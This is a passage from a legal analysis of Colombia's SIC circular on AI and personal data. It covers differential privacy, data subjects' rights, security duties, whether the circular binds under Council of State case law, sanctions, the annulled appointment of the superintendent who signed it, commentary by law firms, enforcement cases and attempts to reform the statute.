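The safest reading is that a developer should choose a suitable technique, test it and record the reasons for its choice. Article 6(e) of Law 1581 sets a firmer rule for some sensitive data. It allows processing for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, but requires measures to remove the data subjects' identities.

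### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy compares what an analysis would produce with and without one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as a calculation with added noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

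Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is never negative and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the record hardly changes the probability. At ε = 1 it is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee.

Randomized response, an old survey method, is a simple example. Suppose the clinic asks 1,000 patients whether they have used illegal drugs in the past month. Each patient secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each patient therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

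A patient who used drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who didn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for "no" answers, with the roles reversed. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Now suppose that 300 patients say "yes". If p is the true share of drug users, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

Setting this equal to 0.30 gives p = 0.10, so the clinic estimates that 10% of patients used drugs. If the 1,000 are a random sample of its patients, the standard error of the "yes" share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. Solving for p doubles the "yes" share, so it also doubles the standard error, to 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%.

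If everyone had answered honestly and 10% had said "yes", the standard error would have been only 0.95 points. To get the same precision with randomized response, the clinic would need more than nine times as many patients. In return, each patient can plausibly deny their answer. If 10% of patients are users, someone who says "yes" has only a 25% chance of being a user.

This is the local version of differential privacy. In the central version, a trusted organization holds the true data and adds noise to what it releases. A developer training a model would normally use the central version, limiting how much each record can change the model and adding noise during training. The clinic would still hold the real records, so it would need ordinary security too.

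The SIC doesn't set a maximum ε. In footnote 9, it quotes the mathematician Valérie Gauthier as saying that the "privacy budget" can depend on how sensitive and valuable the data are. A company could therefore choose ε = 10 and say it uses differential privacy while protecting almost nobody. Noise also tends to reduce a model's accuracy most for small groups, which for a triage model could mean patients with rare conditions. In its impact study, the clinic would have to weigh this loss against the privacy gain.

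### What people can find out

Instruction VII gives data subjects the right to obtain information from data administrators about the processing of their data, at any time and without restrictions. The SIC cites article 4(e) of Law 1581, but that article covers only information about whether data exist. Articles 8(c) and 17(m) support the instruction better because they entitle people to learn, on request, how a controller has used their data. The instruction therefore adds little to the statute as a whole. An organization has ten working days to answer a query, and up to five more if it explains the delay.

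A patient could use this right to learn that the clinic trained a model on their records or used one to rank them. They could probably also get the ranking, because Law 1581 defines personal data as any information that someone can associate with a person, and its article 14 entitles people to all the information linked to their identity in a database.

Getting the reasons for the ranking is harder. United Nations document A/78/310 distinguishes transparency, which means telling people the basics of how an AI project uses their data and what the consequences are, from explainability, which means giving the people AI affects the specific reasons. Instruction VII clearly covers transparency, but the SIC doesn't mention reasons. The best argument for including them comes from C-748 of 2011, in which the Constitutional Court listed the minimum information people must be able to get. Jaramillo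 Londoño reports that the list covers the controller's identity, the purpose, the recipients, how to exercise one's rights and any other information necessary for fair processing. A patient could argue that an unexplained ranking isn't fair, but the Court wasn't considering AI.

Neither the circular nor the list of rights in article 8 of Law 1581 gives people a right to human review of automated decisions. Baker McKenzie reports that Colombia has both this right and a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it cites no provision for either. The firm may have had in mind the Court's statement in C-748 against adverse legal effects based solely on a database, but that statement doesn't establish a right to human review. The SIC's later statements on automated decisions are covered in the discussion of the circular's reception.

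Colombian law comes closest to granting a right to an explanation in its rules on credit. Under Law 2157, a financial or insurance institution that refuses someone credit must give the objective reasons in writing if the person asks. Lenders also can't base a decision exclusively on reports of missed payments, but they can still automate it if the model includes other factors.

### Security that authorities can audit

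Instruction VIII requires organizations to take technological, human, administrative, physical, contractual and any other measures needed to prevent unauthorized access to information and its manipulation, destruction, misuse or disclosure to unauthorized people. The main additions to the security principle in Law 1581 are physical and contractual measures and a requirement that authorities be able to audit all the measures.

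This instruction has the clearest legal basis of the six, because article 19 of Decree 1377 tells the SIC to issue instructions on security measures. The audit requirement also builds on the duty to give the SIC evidence. The clinic would need security test results, a log of changes to the model and records of who opened the training data. The SIC doesn't require regular independent audits here, though it did in its orders to LinkedIn.

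Contracts matter because few clinics train models on their own computers. Decree 1377 already requires a contract with a processor to cover security and confidentiality. The circular has no instruction on sending data abroad, but the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Guias para implementacion del principio de responsabilidad demostrada* (2021) partly covers this. A controller that transfers data to another country must be able to show that it took steps to ensure proper processing there and to secure the records during the transfer, even if the SIC considers that country's protection adequate.

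The circular doesn't mention attacks specific to AI, such as prompting a model until it reproduces its training data. "Unauthorized access" is broad enough to include them, so the clinic should test for them.

### Strategies to guarantee data subjects' rights

In instruction X, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio requires "relevant, efficient and demonstrable" strategies to guarantee the rights in both statutes and their decrees. The instruction creates no new rights. In practice, an organization needs a person or department to handle requests, a simple way for people to make them and a record of the answers. Decree 1377 already required all of this in some form, as well as free access to one's data at least once a month.

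Correcting and deleting personal data is difficult in AI systems. Under Decree 1377, people can ask a controller to delete their data or can revoke their authorization at any time, unless they have a legal or contractual duty to remain in the database. If a patient revokes a clinic's authorization to use their data for training, the clinic may have to keep the medical record, but it can delete the copy in the training set. Deleting that copy doesn't change a model already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would solve the problem, but the cost could be disproportionate for one patient in 80,000.

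The SIC doesn't say whether the clinic must retrain its model. Congress requires companies to update a person's credit score at the same time as they remove the negative data behind it, but this requirement doesn't cover the model that produced the score. The clinic could set a rule in advance, such as leaving out all revoked records the next time it retrains the model, and tell patients about it before they authorize anything. It would then at least have a strategy it could demonstrate, although a patient who wanted their data out immediately might reasonably object that this doesn't guarantee the right.

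## Whether the circular binds, and how it has been received and used

The question of whether the circular binds may mean whether a company must obey the laws the SIC restates in it, whether the company must also do what the SIC added, or whether the SIC can punish a company just for ignoring it. Companies must obey the restated laws regardless of the circular. Laws 1266 and 1581 and their decrees bound data administrators before August 2024 and would still bind them if a court annulled the circular. For example, a company that copies health data from the web without authorization breaks Law 1581, whatever the status of instruction IX.

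The other two questions are harder, and they matter most for the four-part test, the precautionary rule and the privacy impact study, none of which appears in Law 1581.

### The arguments on each side

The argument that the circular is binding rests mainly on statute. Congress gave the SIC power to issue instructions, and Law 1581 requires both controllers (article 17(o)) and processors (article 18(l)) to follow them. The SIC also used a strong verb, "instruye" ("instructs"), to introduce the circular's ten points. On this view, a company that skips the impact study violates the statute as well as the circular.

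One argument against the circular being binding is that the SIC titled it "lineamientos", or guidelines. The SIC used the same word in its *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (2026), the handover report for Cielo Rusinque's time as superintendent. The more serious objection is that an agency can't create duties that aren't in the law. Article 21(e) lets the SIC give instructions on how to bring processing into line with Law 1581, so an instruction that demands more than that law does may fall outside this power. Article 17(o) doesn't solve this problem, because it presumably requires compliance only with instructions that the SIC had the power to give.

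The SIC's internal rules do not settle whether the circular is binding. *Procedimiento Expedicion Actos de Carácter General* (2022), the SIC's manual for preparing general documents, separates administrative acts, which can produce legal effects, from "acts of service", which help the government carry out its tasks. An external circular can be either. The manual lists number 55 of Decree 4886, one of the powers under which the SIC issued the AI circular, among the rules that govern both kinds of act.

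The distinction also determines whether the SIC had to consult the public. Colombia's administrative procedure code requires agencies to publish drafts of specific regulations, set a deadline for comments and keep a public record of them. The SIC applies this requirement to regulatory acts but not to service circulars, because it considers their content only instructive. So if the SIC treats the AI circular as a source of new duties, it also has to accept the consultation requirement. Failure to consult could be a ground for annulment, though probably only if it made a real difference to the outcome.

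### How the Council of State tells the difference

In May 2020, the Consejo de Estado (Council of State), Colombia's highest administrative court, explained when a circular can be challenged in court. The case concerned a 2008 SIC circular that set rules for recording the agency's hearings on disc. A citizen argued that only Congress could change the procedure. The court said that circulars normally can't be challenged because they only inform, guide or repeat existing rules. However, a circular containing a binding decision that changes people's legal position is an administrative act, which courts can review. Courts must judge each circular by its content rather than its name. The court treated the 2008 circular as an administrative act, found that the SIC had the power to issue it and left it in force.

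In the same judgment, the court quoted a 2018 decision which said that an external circular may lead people to make decisions that harm their own interests in a way no law provided for, and that they can then ask a court to annul the circular. A company could make this argument against the AI circular if it paid for an impact study, or abandoned a project because of the precautionary rule.

Calling a circular a clarification doesn't protect it from annulment either. In 2013 the public procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, issued a circular to "specify" which rules applied to government contracts for science and technology. It told public bodies that certain contracts followed private law, including some financing arrangements that the underlying decree didn't mention. In March 2023 the Consejo de Estado (2023) held that the circular was an administrative act because it set rules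 for public bodies and affected the companies bidding for their contracts. It annulled the circular because the agency had no power to regulate.

The SIC describes its circular as harmonizing existing law, but after the 2023 ruling that description is unlikely to keep a court from reviewing what the circular adds. The case also helps the SIC, because the procurement agency could only propose and promote policy, whereas the SIC has an express statutory power to issue instructions. A challenger would have to show that particular instructions exceed that power, which is a narrower argument.

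Strong wording isn't enough to make a circular binding. In August 2020 the agency that supervises notaries issued a circular telling those who qualified for a pension to send it their details within ten days, with no extensions. A judge of the Consejo de Estado (2023) refused to hear a challenge because the circular only asked for information and didn't create or change any right. The verb "instruye" is therefore some evidence of what the SIC intended, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the SIC's circular is binding.

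Applied to the ten instructions, the test probably gives a mixed result:

| Instruction | What the SIC added | Does the addition bind? |
|---|---|---|
| I | A four-part balancing test | Doubtful, because it is a new condition for processing that is otherwise lawful |
| II | A duty to abstain or take precautions when harm is uncertain | Doubtful, because no data protection statute contains it |
| III | A risk system for all data administrators | Probably for controllers, who already have to prove compliance, and less clearly for processors |
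| IV | An impact study before design | Probably, as a way of proving compliance |
| VI | Privacy by design and by default | Probably as a general aim, but not any particular technique |
| VIII | Security measures that authorities can audit | Very likely, because a decree tells the SIC to issue instructions on security |
| V, VII, IX, X | Little or nothing | The statutes and decrees bind anyway |

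These are predictions, and the one for instruction IV is the least certain. It rests on article 27 of Decree 1377, and a skeptical judge could object that a decree can't authorize an agency to create a procedure that Congress left out.

If the SIC penalizes a company for breaching one of the additions, it has to defend that addition as a binding act, which anyone can challenge in court at any time, without having suffered harm. If the SIC instead argues that the circular is only guidance, it probably avoids the lawsuit but cannot uphold the penalty. Colombian law presumes an administrative act valid until a court suspends or annuls it, so a company that disagrees with an instruction would be safer challenging it than ignoring it.

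### What the SIC can do to someone who ignores it

The circular has no penalties of its own. The SIC would have to use article 23 of Law 1581, which allows:

- fines of up to 2,000 times the monthly minimum wage, which it can repeat while the breach continues
- suspension of data processing for up to six months, with a list of corrections to make
- temporary closure of the processing operation if the company doesn't make those corrections in time
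- immediate and permanent closure of an operation that processes sensitive data

The maximum fine in 2024 was more than 2 billion pesos, roughly half a million dollars or a little more. Actual penalties are usually much smaller. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio reported more than 110 data protection sanctions under Rusinque, worth 14.4 billion pesos in total. The average was about 130 million pesos, although some sanctions involved no fine. A suspension or closure would threaten a large AI company far more than a fine.

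On paper, the SIC could impose any of these penalties on a company merely for ignoring the circular, because Article 17(o) of Law 1581 requires companies to follow the SIC's instructions. But Colombian law also requires rules that carry penalties to be reasonably clear in advance. The duty to follow instructions is clear enough when the SIC orders one company to hand over a document by a set date, but much less clear when the instruction tells thousands of companies to weigh advantages against disadvantages.

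Suppose a private clinic trains a triage model without an impact study, and an intruder then steals the patients' records. The SIC can penalize the clinic for poor security under article 4(g) without relying on the circular, though the missing study would help show that the clinic had been careless. If instead nothing goes wrong and the SIC discovers during an inspection that there is no study, the only breach may be of instruction IV, and the clinic would have a serious defense. Most real cases will probably resemble the first, because complaints usually follow an incident that affected someone.

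Under Rusinque, the SIC imposed 24 sanctions in its competition work on people who had failed to follow its instructions. Competition law has its own penalty rules, so these sanctions show only that the agency is willing to bring such cases.

The penalties in article 23 apply only to private persons, so the SIC can't fine a public body or close its database. If the SIC believes that a public hospital has broken the law, it must send the case to the Procuraduría General de la Nación, which disciplines public officials. The duties still apply to public bodies, but the SIC's inability to penalize them is a large gap for AI, since a ministry that uses a model to choose who receives a benefit can do as much damage as a bank.

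### The annulled appointment

On 19 March 2026 the Council of State annulled Rusinque's appointment. According to OlarteMoure's *Consejo de Estado annuls election of the Superintendent of industry and commerce* (2026), the job required ten years of relevant professional experience, and the court counted eight years, six months and 25 days. The court also found that she hadn't properly proved the required postgraduate training.

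She had signed the AI circular under that appointment. According to the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 0322 del 25 de marzo de 2026* (2026), the President named her by decree on 2 February 2024, and she submitted her resignation on the day of the ruling. Because she never validly held the office, the circular might seem invalid too.

A defect in the superintendent's appointment probably doesn't invalidate the circular. Colombian law recognizes the de facto official, a person who holds public office through an appointment that looks valid but turns out to be defective. Such a person's acts normally stand, because the public has no way to check a superintendent's employment history before obeying her. The power to issue instructions also belongs to the office, which undisputedly existed in August 2024. A company could still challenge the circular in court, since lack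 of authority is a recognized ground for annulling an administrative act. But judges would have good reason to reject the argument, because accepting it would cast doubt on everything she had signed in two years.

Her successors can change the circular much more easily than a court can. The Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 1225 del 18 de agosto de 2026* (2026) ended an acting superintendent's twelve-day assignment and made a regular appointment. The new superintendent could amend or withdraw the instructions with another circular, without going to Congress.

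### What lawyers and scholars have made of it

Law firms disagreed about whether the circular is binding. Dentons told clients in *New External Circular No. 002 issued by the SIC which provides Guidelines* (2024), published three weeks after the circular, that circulars are not law as such and that the SIC regards them as interpretative guidelines. In a December 2024 review, Baker McKenzie wrote that organizations "must follow" the circular's instructions, and contrasted them with an earlier SIC publication on AI, which it labeled soft law, meaning rules without formal binding force.

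Dentons is right that a circular ranks below a statute, but that doesn't settle whether companies have to obey it, since decrees also rank below statutes and companies have to obey those. The term "interpretative guidelines" also fits some of the instructions badly. The precautionary rule, for example, can't be an interpretation of a statute that has no such rule. Baker McKenzie gives better advice for a cautious client but doesn't explain where the obligation comes from. It also wrote that data subjects have to follow the instructions, which must be a mistake.

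A third reading, in Umana's *AI Legislative Guide* (2025) for the Colombian firm Brigard Urrutia, falls between the other two. It calls the circular "a guide" but describes the impact assessment as mandatory for high-risk systems. This may be the most accurate of the three. The Council of State looks at a document's content, so a circular can be mostly guidance and still contain a binding rule.

Umana also noted that no single agency regulates AI in Colombia. The SIC, the copyright office and the financial regulator each deal with their own part. This probably explains some of the attention the circular received, because a company looking for Colombian AI rules in late 2024 would have found few others. The judiciary's governing council had guidelines, Agreement PCSJA24-12243, but they cover the use of AI by judges and their staff.

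Scholars were arguing about this kind of document before the SIC issued the circular. In *El soft law en derecho administrativo y su control judicial en Colombia*, Martínez Jurado (2018) objected that agencies use circulars, guides and instructions that supposedly bind nobody but have real legal effects. He argued that agencies issue them informally and that their supposed lack of force puts them beyond judicial review, which he wanted to change. His concern applies directly to the AI circular. A small company that receives a letter from the SIC asking for its impact study will probably write one rather than spend years finding out whether it has to.

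The Council of State already reviews circulars that contain decisions, but this is only a partial remedy because it is slow. The procurement agency's 2013 circular was in force for more than nine years before the court annulled it, and the lawsuit took eight. AI changes every few months, so such a slow remedy is little help to a company that has to decide what to do now.

In his master's thesis, *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Vesga Patiño (2025) defended soft law as a temporary way to govern AI. He argued that rigid legislation has trouble keeping up with the technology, and that nonbinding principles can reduce risks and prepare for firmer rules, provided they stay within the constitutional limits on public authorities. The circular fits his description in some respects, since the SIC wrote it quickly and can revise it. But his argument works best for documents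 that are openly nonbinding. The SIC has kept some of the advantages of soft law while using the language of obligation, so companies bear the burden of not knowing whether the circular binds them.

### How the SIC has used it

Baker McKenzie knew of no SIC enforcement against AI up to 10 December 2024. The SIC reported that, by the time Rusinque left, it had opened investigations into Meta over the training of AI and into xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images. It had also penalized the online marketplace MercadoLibre and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin), for improper processing of sensitive data.

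The SIC's handover report doesn't connect any of the four cases to the circular. This is only weak evidence that they weren't enforcement of it, since the report gives each case only a few words. Stronger evidence is that the SIC can bring all four under Law 1581, so the circular would at most help to explain what the statute requires.

The clearest example is World, which collects sensitive biometric data by scanning people's irises to confirm that each user is a unique human being. In October 2025 the SIC ordered the closure of World's data operation in Colombia, and it confirmed the decision in June 2026. The SIC didn't need the circular to do this, because Law 1581 already requires authorization and article 23 allows the SIC to close an operation that handles sensitive data. The case shows how severe the law can be when a company builds its business on sensitive data, but it doesn't test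 whether the SIC's ten instructions bind.

The Meta investigation could become a better test because it concerns AI training. If the SIC finds that Meta used Colombians' data without valid authorization, it could base its decision on article 9 of Law 1581 and cite instruction IX as support. It would need the circular much more if it accused Meta of failing the four-part test or of designing a model without an impact study. The investigation does not itself establish a violation, and Meta could contest both the facts and the SIC's jurisdiction.

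The SIC can also use other laws against AI companies. In the handover report, it listed data processing in AI systems as a challenge, along with manipulative website design and new kinds of online commerce. It also called for an update of the consumer statute, Law 1480 of 2011. When the SIC warns a company about misleading claims for an AI product, it acts as consumer authority under that law. Such warnings don't enforce the circular, even though they may concern the same chatbot.

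In March 2025 the SIC issued further guidance, an opinion on calls made with AI. Such an opinion has less force than a circular, because under the administrative procedure code an agency's answer to a query binds nobody unless a law provides otherwise. The judge who rejected the notaries case applied that rule to a legal opinion challenged in the same lawsuit. An SIC opinion is still a good guide to what its investigators are likely to think.

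In 2025 the SIC also issued a circular for financial technology companies and answered comments about automated decisions, which matter a great deal in a sector where software may approve or refuse a loan in seconds. This circular has the same limits as the AI one. The SIC can tell lenders how to inform applicants and how to prove that they handle data properly, but it can't create a general right to human review of automated refusals. Baker McKenzie advises companies to ask for separate authorization for automated decisions, with its own tick box, which is stricter than many lenders might expect. The advice follows fairly naturally from the rule that people must know each specific purpose, and lenders can follow it cheaply.

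### Attempts to change the statute

In the circular, the SIC argued that existing statutes already apply to AI, but it has since worked to change them. In December 2025 it published a study of gaps in the data protection regime and the challenges AI poses for habeas data. The study was connected with CONPES 4144, the national AI policy the government adopted that year. The SIC also promoted Bill 274 of 2025, which would have modernized Law 1581, and in April 2026 it listed the bill's approval in first debate among its achievements.

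The SIC can support the bill without contradicting its view that Law 1581 covers AI, because a statute can apply to a technology and still deal with it badly. An old traffic code, for example, applies to electric scooters without saying where people should ride them. But the SIC's support for the bill weakens any claim that its additions were in Law 1581 all along. If Congress had already required impact studies, for instance, there would be less reason to ask it for a new law.

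The bill seems to have lapsed in June 2026, so its supporters would have to start again in the Congress that took office that July. General AI legislation has also moved slowly. Baker McKenzie counted seven AI bills in December 2024, all at an early stage. A new statutory law could settle the dispute over the circular by adopting the circular's additions, rejecting them or giving the SIC clearer power to regulate. Statutory laws must go through a special procedure, so even a popular bill would take a while to replace the SIC's instructions.
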